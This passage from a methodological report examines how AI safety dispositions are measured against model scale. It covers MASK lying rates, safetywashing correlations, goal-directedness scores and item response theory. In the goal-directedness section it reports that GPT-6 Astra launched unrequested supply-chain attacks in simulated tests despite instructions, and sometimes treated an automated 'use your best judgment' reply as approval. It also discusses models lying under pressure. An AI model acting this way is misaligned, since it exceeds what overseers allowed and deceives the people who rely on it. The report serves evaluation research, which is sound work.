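| Llama 4 Maverick | 53.5% | 49.8% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.7% | 87.3% | 89% |

The last column, the share of items with a clear belief, is the lie rate over all items divided by the lie rate over items with a clear belief. CWM is slightly ahead of Qwen3-Coder on the first score and behind it on the second, but both differences are within the margin of error. gpt-oss-120b has a large lead with either denominator.

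The choice of denominator can also decide whether a model passes a safety limit. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical forum post, reports that xAI had set a 50% limit on dishonesty in MASK. CWM lied on 47.4% of all items but on 55.2% of those with a clear belief, so it would meet a 50% limit only if all items were counted.

Comparisons over time are difficult because the test has changed. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) uses a modified version of MASK, and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) includes a correction to its MASK results made five days after release.

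It is also unclear how well MASK scores predict behavior in other settings. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the scores of 12 models with how often they won as the impostor in a game that rewards deception, and found no significant relationship. With only 12 models, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate correlation, and winning takes skill as well as a willingness to deceive.

### "Lying Is Just a Phase"

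In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) makes the much bolder claim that reasoning and truthfulness work against each other in small models and reinforce each other in large ones, with the relationship switching near 3.5 billion parameters. The paper covers 63 base models from 16 families.

Amin measures reasoning with HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, and truthfulness with the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. For each pair of neighboring model sizes in a family, Amin divides the change in TruthfulQA score by the change in HellaSwag score. A negative result means that truthfulness fell as reasoning improved.

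None of this measures lying, because the test neither elicits a model's beliefs nor pressures the model to contradict them. Base models also imitate human text, which often repeats misconceptions. A small model may not know a misconception, a larger one may learn it, and a still larger one may learn that it is false. The score would fall and then rise as models grow, but the middle model's error would count as an honest mistake in the two-by-two table. Amin acknowledges that earlier researchers had documented this U-shaped curve.

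The figure of 3.5 billion comes from Pythia, a family of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and is not a general threshold. Amin's estimates for other families range from 0.12 billion for OPT to 7 billion for Falcon, and the Phi and Qwen3 families show no change of sign. Even for Pythia, the 95% interval runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion, which extends past the largest model in the family.

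The evidence for a change of sign within Pythia is also questionable. The abstract reports a correlation of −0.989 between the two scores below the critical size of 3.5 billion parameters, but according to the paper's introduction, this correlation covers all eight models. The reported p-value of 0.00004 is also too low for the six models below that size. It comes from a permutation test, which compares the result with random reorderings of the data, and six values have only 720 orderings, so the p-value could not be below about 0.001. If the scores fall almost exactly on a declining line up to 12 billion parameters, a reversal at 3.5 billion is unlikely.

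Two of the supporting results are also weak:

- The negative correlation turns positive when Amin divides both scores by the model's width (the length of its internal vectors). Amin concedes that this can create a spurious correlation. Suppose HellaSwag rises from 30% to 60% and TruthfulQA falls from 25% to 20% while width grows tenfold. The divided scores go from 30 to 6 and from 25 to 2, so they now fall together.
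- The abstract reports that adding a "truth direction" to a small model's activations corrects 60% of misaligned outputs. The 60% is the share of prompts on which the output changed. In one example, the model had to complete an argument about whether penguins can fly, and the supposedly corrected answer calls the Antarctic a paradise for penguins.

This leaves some evidence that scores on a truthfulness test can fall before they rise as models get larger, at sizes that depend on the training recipe. Studying lying would require running a test like MASK on the same model ladders, which is hard with base models because they don't reliably follow instructions.

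### Correlating a safety score with capability

A researcher can check more generally whether a safety test mostly measures ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most, and treated it as a single capability score. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the benchmark results. They then calculated its rank correlation with the models' scores on each safety test, where a higher score means safer behavior.

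| Test | What it covers | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Power-seeking and harm in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, math scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. When a developer reports a rising TruthfulQA score as progress on safety, the score may therefore reflect little more than a more capable model. The paper calls this kind of reporting safetywashing.

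The check can also expose a poor choice of metric, for example when measuring calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Across language models, one common measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy, while the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 0.96. A scaling curve based on the Brier score would therefore mostly show accuracy.

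Ren and colleagues are mainly concerned with high positive correlations, and they describe the results for MACHIAVELLI and sycophancy as low. In a scaling study, a strong negative correlation is just as suspect. In the worked example above, the share of items without a lie fell as the model gained knowledge, even though its honesty given a belief did not change, so ability distorted the score downward.

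A good test of honesty could still correlate highly with capability. *Safetywashing* lists, among the arguments people make about machine ethics, the view that smarter AI systems will be more moral. If that view were correct, even a perfect test of honesty would correlate with capability, and controlling for capability would remove real differences in honesty.

To see how, let x be the logarithm of model size, c the capability score and h the honesty score. The correlation between size and honesty with capability held constant is

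(r_xh − r_xc × r_ch) / √((1 − r_xc²)(1 − r_ch²))

Suppose size correlates with capability at 0.9, capability with honesty at 0.8, and size with honesty at 0.72. The numerator of the partial correlation is 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0, so the trend between size and honesty disappears after controlling for capability. The same correlations would arise if size made models more capable and capability made them more honest, or if the test simply rewarded knowledge, so the calculation cannot distinguish between these explanations.

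Adjusting for capability may not be practical on a single ladder. If size and capability correlate at 0.99, only 2% of the variation in size is left after removing capability, and the estimate will be mostly noise. Dividing by ability, as some measures of goal-directedness do, has other problems.

Whether to adjust an honesty score for capability depends on the question. There is no reason to remove the effect of capability when forecasting how often a larger model will lie, because the larger model will have that capability. To check whether a test measures honesty, it is more informative to run an experiment that changes one thing at a time. Supplying a missing fact should raise accuracy but have little effect on how often the model is honest when it has a belief. An instruction to be honest should raise that rate and have little effect on accuracy. In the MASK study, such an instruction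 raised the honesty score by 12.2 points for Llama 2 7B and 8.8 points for Llama 2 13B. Repeating the comparison at every size in a series of models would show whether the score responds to honesty in small models as well as large ones.

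## Measuring goal-directedness relative to ability

A model that fails to reach a goal may lack the ability or may not use all the ability it has. Success rates combine ability with the use of it, much as truthfulness scores combine knowledge with honesty. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out an unrequested attack on simulated outside software in 6.3% of runs, and the later GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). We can't tell from these rates alone whether ability or inclination changed.

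The rate of completed attacks is the chance that a model attempts an attack multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Sol completed attacks in about 6% of runs and Astra in about 29%, and this gap could reflect a difference in ability, inclination, or both. If both models attempted an attack in 30% of runs, Sol succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%, so they differed only in ability. If half of each model's attempts succeeded, Sol attempted an attack in 12.6% of runs and Astra in 58.4%, so they differed only in inclination.

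Ability almost certainly changed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra broke into a heavily defended simulated company network in every run it completed, while Sol failed every time. The evidence on inclination is mixed. In AISI's simulations, Astra took part in a range of attack activities more often than the earlier models, and the difference was not limited to completed attacks. Astra also often asked for permission first, which the earlier models never did, but it sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment as approval. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of web browsing and office work, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. Any increase in inclination may therefore be specific to situations like the one AISI tested.

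### A score that takes ability into account

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

Here R is the model's average result on a task, R₀ is the average result of choosing actions at random, and R* is the average result the model would get if it fully used its relevant abilities. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means performance no better than random. A score above 1 means the researchers underestimated the model's ability. A model can score 1 on a task it does badly if it does as well as its abilities allow.

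They tested this on tasks with three to five toy blocks, each 5 to 10 cm tall. Models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them | Estimating a block's height |
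| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible | Listing, evaluating and selecting arrangements |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same and build the towers, despite random changes to actions and distracting text | The same three, and building a specified arrangement |
| Combined | Do the same, but measure the blocks first | All five |

Nobody can observe R* directly, so Everitt and colleagues simulated it. For Information Gathering, the procedure is as follows:

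1. Ask the model to estimate the height of one block, as its only task, and record its errors over many runs.
2. Take the block heights from a run of the tower task and add a randomly chosen error from step 1 to each.
3. Select the two blocks that now appear tallest and record their true combined height. The average over 10,000 simulations is R*.
4. Select two blocks at random in each simulation and record their combined height. The average is R₀.

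The other simulations also use the number of arrangements the model listed, its errors in evaluating them, and the number of blocks it put in the wrong tower when selecting or building one.

### A worked example

With five blocks of 5 to 10 cm, two random blocks have an average combined height of 15 cm and the two tallest have 17.5 cm. Even perfect measurement therefore adds only 2.5 cm. Suppose four models of increasing size get these results:

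| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, R₀ | 15.0 cm | 15.0 cm | 15.0 cm | 15.0 cm |
| Full use of ability, R* | 15.1 cm | 15.8 cm | 16.6 cm | 17.4 cm |
| Actual result, R | 15.3 cm | 15.6 cm | 16.0 cm | 16.4 cm |
| GD | 3.0 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Change in GD if R changes by 0.2 cm | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The towers get taller with model size, but from Model 2 onward the models use a shrinking share of their ability. Model 1's score is meaningless because its height estimates are so poor that using them fully would add only 0.1 cm. A small error in R can therefore move the score from 3 to 1 or 5.

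Errors of 0.2 cm are realistic. The combined height of two random blocks has a standard deviation of about 2 cm, so the average of 30 runs has a standard error of almost 0.4 cm, although using the same blocks to calculate R, R* and R₀ removes part of this error. The problem is worst for the smallest models in a ladder, where a single extreme score can determine the slope. Researchers should report all three averages and decide before the test how large R* − R₀ must be for a score to count. For tasks with the same units, adding up the numerators and denominators before dividing is also safer than averaging the separate scores.

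### Most models fell short

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they seemed to fall somewhat short on Information Gathering and the Combined task, though the gap was small enough to be uncertain. Several models were fully goal-directed on Cognitive Effort.

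Much of the shortfall came from measuring too little. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then went ahead without them and ended up with a suboptimal tower.

The results also show that a more able model can get a lower goal-directedness score than a less able one that performs the task equally well. On Plan and Execute, no model did the task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they built towers as well during the full task as in the separate building test. The GPT-4 models built almost perfectly in the separate test but did no better than other models on the full task, so they got lower scores.

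The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar on a test of how persistently the models rebuilt a falling tower. This is some evidence of a stable disposition, but all the tests used blocks and several shared the same subtasks. Everitt and colleagues think establishing the measure would ideally take hundreds of tasks in tens of domains.

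Prompts had a moderate effect. On Information Gathering, Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, its results remained far below those simulated for full use of its ability.

### How well a goal predicts behavior

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behavior. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two predictions of a system's decisions. One assumes that the system pursues a particular goal, and the other that it acts at random:

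MEG = max E[Σ (ln π*(d) − ln(1/k))]

The sum is over the system's decisions. For each decision, d is the action the system takes, k is the number of available actions, and π*(d) is the probability that the goal-based prediction gives to d. The expectation is over the system's actual behavior. To allow for imperfect agents, the maximum is over all achievable levels of success. For each level, the prediction is the most random policy that reaches it, which adds no other assumptions. For a single decision, this policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(βU), where U is the action's expected utility and β is chosen so that the policy reaches that level of success.

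Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction gives this move a probability of 0.8, so its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. A random prediction averages ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

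MEG does not normalize for skill. One mouse might always see where the cheese is but go there only 80% of the time, while another has poor eyesight, identifies the correct side 80% of the time, and always goes where the cheese appears to be. If a researcher records only the cheese's true position and the mouse's movement, both mice have an MEG of 0.19. Everitt and colleagues' score distinguishes them. With a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, both mice average 0.6, and random movement averages 0. Full use of ability would give the first mouse an average of 1 and the second 0.6, so their scores are 0.6/1 = 0.6 and 0.6/0.6 = 1.

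MEG could also distinguish the two mice if the researcher recorded what each one saw, since the second mouse's movement follows perfectly from what it saw. In a language model, the corresponding mistake often happens inside the network, where it is much harder to record.

MEG also depends on the number of decisions. The 80% mouse gets a total of 1.93 over ten choices, while a perfect mouse gets 0.69 for one choice. Dividing by the maximum would correct for this. The basic measure also doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese still gets 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues suggest adding a minus sign when a system does worse than random.

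The experiments in the MEG paper used a small grid world and no language models. The paper notes that computing MEG for a language model's text would reveal little, because any deterministic policy looks perfectly goal-directed toward its own actions if the range of utility functions is wide enough. Neither measure shows whether a model's failures are consistent, as error-incoherence does.

### When ability tests also depend on effort

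If a model does not use its full ability on the separate tests, R* will be too low and GD too high. "Effort" here means only the share of its ability that a model uses. If the gain over random choice is proportional to effort, GD is the effort on the full task divided by the effort on the separate tests. This alone can produce a trend:

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
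| Effort on the full task | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Effort on the separate tests | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| Measured GD | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The height-estimation test is particularly vulnerable because a model can improve its estimate by taking more readings. For an 8 cm block, the standard error is 0.46 cm for the average of three readings and 0.18 cm for the average of 20. In one published run, Gemini 1.5 Flash took three readings, averaged them and stopped. A model that takes three readings per block on both the separate test and the tower task should score about 1, while one that takes 20 on the test and five on the task will score lower, even though its towers are probably taller. Everitt and colleagues use the number of readings on this test as a second measure of goal-directedness, so the test does not measure ability alone.

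They assume that short tasks require less goal-directedness than long ones. They argue that their results support this, because otherwise the models would have appeared fully goal-directed or the length of the text would have explained the shortfall. The results suggest that the models used more of their ability on the short tasks, but they don't show that the models used all of it, so the published scores are probably closer to upper limits than to exact values.

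Capability tests in general can underestimate a model's ability. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports AISI's warning that its results show the models' minimum capabilities, not their upper limits. AISI has also found that letting agents use more computation changes both their measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to advance. Cheating, by contrast, can make a model look more able than it is.

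For height estimation, a researcher can avoid most of the problem by having every model estimate heights from a fixed number of readings. For other abilities, trying several encouraging prompts and larger budgets helps. Choosing the best of several noisy results would overestimate ability, so researchers should use half of the runs to choose the prompt and the other half to measure ability. They can then calculate GD with each reasonable estimate of ability. If the slope of GD against model size changes sign between estimates, the data do not support a trend.

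### Combining abilities as a separate skill

A model may be able to measure blocks and build towers but not realize that the task requires it to measure carefully before building. Everitt and colleagues checked the logs and found that the models nearly always understood what to do, though on three tasks some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. Gemini 1.5 Pro's remark about taking more readings also suggests that it understood.

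The researchers also led the three Gemini models through the subtasks one by one within a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to do the whole task themselves, so the length of the conversation does not fully explain the shortfall. But the researchers were also telling the models what to do next, so the models did not need to combine their abilities. It would help to add a third condition in which the model gets a complete written plan but has to carry it out alone. If the plan closes most of the gap, the models lacked planning skill; if not, incomplete effort becomes a more likely explanation.

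In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate ability from goal pursuit by holding difficulty constant. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, navigate grids with walls. It made fewer optimal moves on grids that were larger or had more walls, which could easily be due to limited ability. But rotating or mirroring a grid, which leaves its difficulty unchanged, made no significant difference.

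They also tested whether the model gets distracted. The model succeeded in every run on a grid where it had to fetch a key to open a door. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. Lack of skill probably doesn't explain this, since the second grid was easier. However, the instructions explained what keys and doors do, so the model may have thought the key was part of the task.

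Arghal and colleagues then used probes to reconstruct a rough map of the grid from the model's activations, and found that the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. With a more precise map, researchers could tell whether the model made a wrong move because of a wrong belief about the grid or despite a correct one.

### Long tasks and the model's own goals

Long agent tasks rarely divide into subtasks with clear scores, which makes R* hard to simulate. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), as Arghal and colleagues summarize it, argues more broadly that behavioral measures break down when goals are coarse or underspecified, when there is uncertainty, and when several agents interact.

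For long tasks, researchers can instead measure whether an agent keeps to its goal over time. *Technical Report* (2025) studies departures from the goal, or goal drift, in agents that manage stock portfolios and face competing goals, such as raising profits and reducing emissions. When the researchers asked the agents what their goal was, the answers generally matched their behavior. This match is closer than most studies of stated values have found, perhaps because the question was about a specific goal in the current task.

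Measuring drift partly controls for ability, because an agent that pursues its goal well early in a run has shown that it has the basic skills. If it later stops pursuing the goal, the cause could still be difficulty with long contexts. One could check this by giving a fresh copy of the agent a short summary of the situation and seeing whether it pursues the assigned goal.

All these tests give the model a goal, so a high score shows only that the model pursues goals it is given, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. Developers may also have trained models to answer briefly and finish quickly, which conflicts with taking many measurements. A low score on the block tasks could therefore reflect strong pursuit of a different goal.

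To study a model's own goals, researchers need situations in which the model pursues something nobody asked for. Even then, the assigned goal may explain the behavior. For example, an agent in a security test might attack software outside the permitted scope because this helps it complete the test. To help determine whether the agent tends to attack regardless of its assigned goal, researchers could rerun the simulation with a task that the attack cannot advance.

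### No established trend with scale

None of these results supports a scaling law for goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues' eight models come from three developers and do not form a model ladder, and their abilities were not strongly related to their goal-directedness. The study excluded runs in which a model did not finish within a reasonable number of steps. Smaller models had more of these runs, so excluding them could have raised those models' scores. The study has no results for reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies. Arghal and colleagues tested only one language model, and AISI's comparison covers successive OpenAI models that differ in much more than size.

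A proper test would use instruction-tuned models from one ladder. The tasks would need to be easy enough that the smallest model would do clearly better than random choice if it used its full ability. Smaller models would also need more runs. In the worked example, Model 2 could gain 0.8 cm from full use of its ability and Model 4 could gain 2.4 cm, so Model 2 needs about nine times as many runs for an equally precise score.

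## Estimating a latent trait from many items

A model's rate depends on which items (questions or scenarios) a test contains. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for human exams, accounts for this by estimating each item's properties together with a latent trait for each model. A latent trait is an unobserved number that, if the theory is right, explains a model's answers to all the items.

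### The two-parameter logistic model

The standard version is the two-parameter logistic (2PL) model. The probability that a model with trait θ succeeds on an item is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The log-odds of success are therefore a(θ − b). The item's difficulty, b, is the trait level at which success is 50% likely. Its discrimination, a, is how steeply the log-odds rise with the trait. A model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time if a is 1 and 95% of the time if a is 3, so the item with the higher a separates models near its difficulty more sharply.

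For a disposition, "success" can mean showing the behavior. Suppose two models both have a trait value of 0. One takes a test of strong provocations, with difficulties of −1, and shows the behavior on 73% of items. The other takes a milder test, with difficulties of 1, and shows it on 27%. The rates differ by 46 points, but the formula accounts for difficulty and gives both models the same trait estimate.

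To estimate the item difficulties from two tests on one scale, researchers need some models that took both tests or some items that appear in both. The scale has no natural zero or unit, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, so researchers often set the average trait in their sample to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. A slope in these units can change when they add models and refit, unless they keep the old item parameters fixed.

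*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu et al., 2026) applied IRT to 6,612 model checkpoints and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. The latent trait rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. If that holds, the log-odds on every item are also linear in log compute, with a slope proportional to the item's discrimination. After a one-time calibration of the items, 50 questions per benchmark were enough to estimate a scaling curve. But all ten benchmarks measure capabilities, and we don't yet know whether any disposition scales as smoothly.

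### When too much and too little both fail

In the 2PL model, more of the trait always makes success more likely. This makes sense for an exam, where extra knowledge does no harm, but not for risk aversion, which can be too strong or too weak.

The same problem appears in safety tests. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted 2PL models to the results of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. A model succeeds on HarmBench by refusing harmful requests, and on OR-Bench-Hard by answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models with higher trait estimates on HarmBench and a similar refusal benchmark tended to have lower estimates on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A single "safety" factor fitted badly and explained only 47% of the variance in the models' traits. Three factors, which the researchers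 call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%.

### The two-sided model

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues replace the single difficulty with a lower limit l and an upper limit u. A model succeeds if its trait lies between them. The obvious formula multiplies a rising 2PL curve by a falling one:

σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Narrow items then wrongly appear hard for every model. Suppose a model that may favor red or blue has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot has $100 and the blue pot has $101, even a slight preference for red causes failure. If the blue pot has $200 instead, only a strong preference for red does. The first item allows a narrower range of preferences, but a model without a preference should succeed on both every time.

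Dividing by the peak fixes the midpoint but makes success at the limits too likely, so the slope also has to be steeper for narrow items. For an item with limits of 0 and 1 and a base slope a of 1, the two corrections work as follows:

| Version | Success at the midpoint | Success at either limit |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the two curves | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Divided by its peak | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| With a steeper slope as well | 1.00 | 0.52 |

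The final formula is

P(θ) = σ(s(θ − l)) × σ(s(u − θ)) / σ(sr)²

Here r = (u − l)/2 is half the width of the range, and s = a + e^(1/r) − 1 is the adjusted slope. With a base slope of 1, the probability of success at the limits is always between 0.50 and 0.57, so each limit has roughly the same meaning as difficulty in the 2PL model. If one limit goes to infinity, the formula becomes the 2PL model.

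In an example from Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, the earlier choice between a certain $10 and two gambles has limits of −3 and 1 on a scale of risk aversion. With a base slope of 1, r is 2 and s is e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, so dividing by σ(3.30)² multiplies the product of the two sigmoids by 1.075. At a trait level of 0, the probability of success is 1.075 × σ(4.95) × σ(1.65) = 1.075 × 0.993 × 0.839 ≈ 0.90.

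| Risk aversion, θ | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.17 |

To estimate a model's trait, researchers record y = 1 for each success and y = 0 for each failure, and find the θ that maximizes

Σ [y ln P(θ) + (1 − y) ln(1 − P(θ))]

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the trait value that makes the observed answers most probable. For example, success on items with limits of −3 and 1 but failure on items with limits of −1 and 3 suggests a trait value below −1.

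GPT-4.1 sets the limits. It reads a description of each bias level from −3 to 3 and judges whether a model at that level would still choose the right option.

### Steering models along the scale

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested the method on a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to speak confidently about things one doesn't know. They wrote easy three-option questions so that failures would reflect bias more than inability. The main text reports about 250 questions per disposition, but the appendix lists 348 to 359.

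Twelve models answered the questions without a system prompt and with each of seven graded system prompts, which ranged from an absolute preference for one extreme (−3) through neutrality (0) to an absolute preference for the other (3). The correlation between the level in the prompt and the estimated trait was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and disposition. Most of the exceptions were on introversion, where only four of the 12 models reached 0.9. The correlation for introversion was 0.12 for Nemotron, 0.30 for the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B and 0.60 for GPT-4o. The same Qwen model reached only 0.41 on risk aversion.

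The paper interprets the low introversion scores of Nemotron and GPT-4o as resistance to the prompts, but the estimation could also have produced them. When the prompt asked for extreme introversion, Nemotron's estimate was 2.74, near the extraverted end. When a model fails almost every item, either end of the scale fits its answers about equally well, so Nemotron's estimate may be at the wrong end. On ultracrepidarianism, o1's estimate under the −3 prompt was −13.68 with a standard error of 393, so the data hardly constrained it.

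High correlations show at least that the scale responds to instructions. However, the prompts closely resemble the descriptions GPT-4.1 used to set the limits. The strong risk-aversion prompt, for instance, tells the model to choose the safe option unless the risky one is worth more than twice as much. Correlations also don't show whether the units are right. For example, under the prompt for extreme ultracrepidarianism (level 3), the 12 estimates ranged from −0.18 to 1.67.

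The method is weakest when models have no system prompt, which is the condition a scaling study would normally plot. For risk aversion in this condition, 11 of the 12 models had a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit) of 0.12 or less. A nearly unbiased model succeeds on most items, so there are few failures to estimate its trait from.

### A larger set of items

The October 2026 battery by Romero and colleagues extends the approach to 28 propensities in five groups: survival, needs, personality, influence and values. Each item separates two neighboring levels of a propensity. In one cooperativeness scenario, the choice is to process data on a shared cluster in an hour, or to work alone for five hours, miss a deadline and lose a $500 fee. Someone with a mild preference for independence should still share the cluster.

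The number of items varies widely, from 48 for conformity to 420 for half of the propensities. The limits are least certain for items whose ranges stop at zero. In its blind ratings of the items, GPT-5.1 matched only 8–9% of these ranges, compared with 53–60% of those that extended two levels past zero. Items that stop at zero matter most because they separate a mild bias from none, and many models without a special prompt probably fall in that region. Romero and colleagues have not yet used the battery to estimate any model's traits, and they note that there is no ground truth for the right ranges.

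### Reliability

Before plotting a trait against model size, researchers should check that a second measurement would give a similar result. In the 2PL model, an item with discrimination a and success rate P contributes information a²P(1 − P), and the standard error of the trait estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. A hundred items with a discrimination of 1 and a success rate of 50% give a standard error of 0.20. If the success rate on those items is 98%, the standard error is 0.71.

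On safety tests where most models do well, the trait scale can spread out models with similar scores. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), 67 of 77 models scored above 95% on one benchmark, yet their estimated traits ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Without standard errors, it is unclear how much of this spread is noise.

Reliability also depends on how much the models differ:

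reliability = variance of the true trait / (variance of the true trait + standard error²)

With a standard error of 0.20, reliability is 0.96 if the trait has a standard deviation of 1 across models, but 0.69 if the standard deviation is 0.3. A test that reliably ranks models from many developers may therefore be too noisy to rank the models in a single ladder.

These formulas assume that the response model is correct. In the steering experiment, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model got an introversion-scale estimate of 1.53 under a mildly introverted prompt and 0.14 under a mildly extraverted one, with standard errors of about 0.1. The estimates are in the wrong order, and they differ by many times the standard error. It is safer to estimate the trait from two separate halves of the items, with different prompt wordings, and check how well the two estimates agree.

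### Prediction of new behavior

A trait should also predict behavior on items not used to estimate it. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained a classifier for each model to predict which questions that model would answer correctly, using 18 ratings of the abilities each question requires. They then added each question's limits on three propensities as inputs and measured the change in the classifier's AUROC.

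Across six existing benchmarks, including law-school and college entrance exams, the average gain was 0.019 on benchmarks that the classifier had not seen (p = 0.0068), and 10 of the 12 models improved. On new questions from benchmarks that it had seen, the gain was 0.0015 and not statistically significant (p = 0.38).

The first result is encouraging but small. It is also indirect, because the paper describes the added inputs as properties of the questions, not as estimates of the models' traits. The result therefore shows that the limits contain some information about success. A more direct test would estimate each model's trait from, say, financial scenarios and use it to predict the model's behavior in medical ones. That prediction should beat one based on the model's plain average and capability score. Questionnaire traits would probably do poorly on this test, since self-reports often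 fail to predict behavior.

### The same meaning for small and large models

A test has measurement invariance if respondents with the same level of the trait give the same distribution of answers regardless of group. *Position* (2025), which argues for developing tests specifically for AI, calls this necessary for valid comparisons between populations. In a scaling study, the groups are small and large models.

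Measurement invariance has three forms, each stricter than the last. Configural invariance means that the same items measure the same trait in both groups. Metric invariance also requires each item to have the same discrimination in both groups, and scalar invariance adds the same requirement for difficulty. A scaling curve compares trait levels, so it needs scalar invariance. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025), a study of household energy use, accepts metric and scalar invariance if adding each restriction changes three measures of fit by at most 0.01.

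One can look for individual items that drift by fitting, for each item,

log-odds = aθ + c + dx

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of model size, and d is the change in log-odds per tenfold increase in size among models with the same trait. Without drift, d is zero.

The estimate of θ can itself absorb some of the drift. Suppose a small and a large model are equally sycophantic, but the large one recognizes five of the 20 items from a well-known test and is careful on them. If all discriminations are 1 and its log-odds fall by 2 on those items, the results are approximately:

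| | Five recognized items | Other 15 items | Apparent change in trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| True change | −2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| First estimate | −1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| After removing the five items | Not used | 0 | 0 |

At first, the large model seems less sycophantic and all 20 items seem to drift. The researcher should remove the items with the largest drift, estimate the trait from the rest and test again. This works only if most items are stable. If all 20 drifted together, the result would be indistinguishable from a change in the trait, so the researcher needs independent reasons to trust some of the items.

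Small samples can also make the test unreliable. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) applied a similar regression to students' exam answers and flagged items with significant shifts of more than 0.6 in log-odds. One item had an estimated shift of 76.6, which would multiply the odds by more than 10^33. The regression probably failed, as it can when everyone in one group gives the same answer.

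*GYROval* (2026) reports that some survey researchers consider strict invariance too demanding for comparisons between cultures. For scaling curves, the size of the drift matters more than whether it is exactly zero. An average drift of 0.05 per tenfold increase in model size is small relative to a slope of 0.5, but it could account for most of a slope of 0.06. None of the disposition studies above tests whether its items measure the same thing in small and large models.

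### Whether human questionnaires measure the same traits in models

Factor analysis looks for a few underlying traits that explain which answers go together. In human data, answers to personality questionnaires tend to form five groups, known as the Big Five. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study that failed to recover these groups in language models. It also cites a 2023 study of three models in which the five-factor structure fitted badly even where Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability based on how well items agree, looked acceptable. A shared response bias can raise alpha by making items agree.

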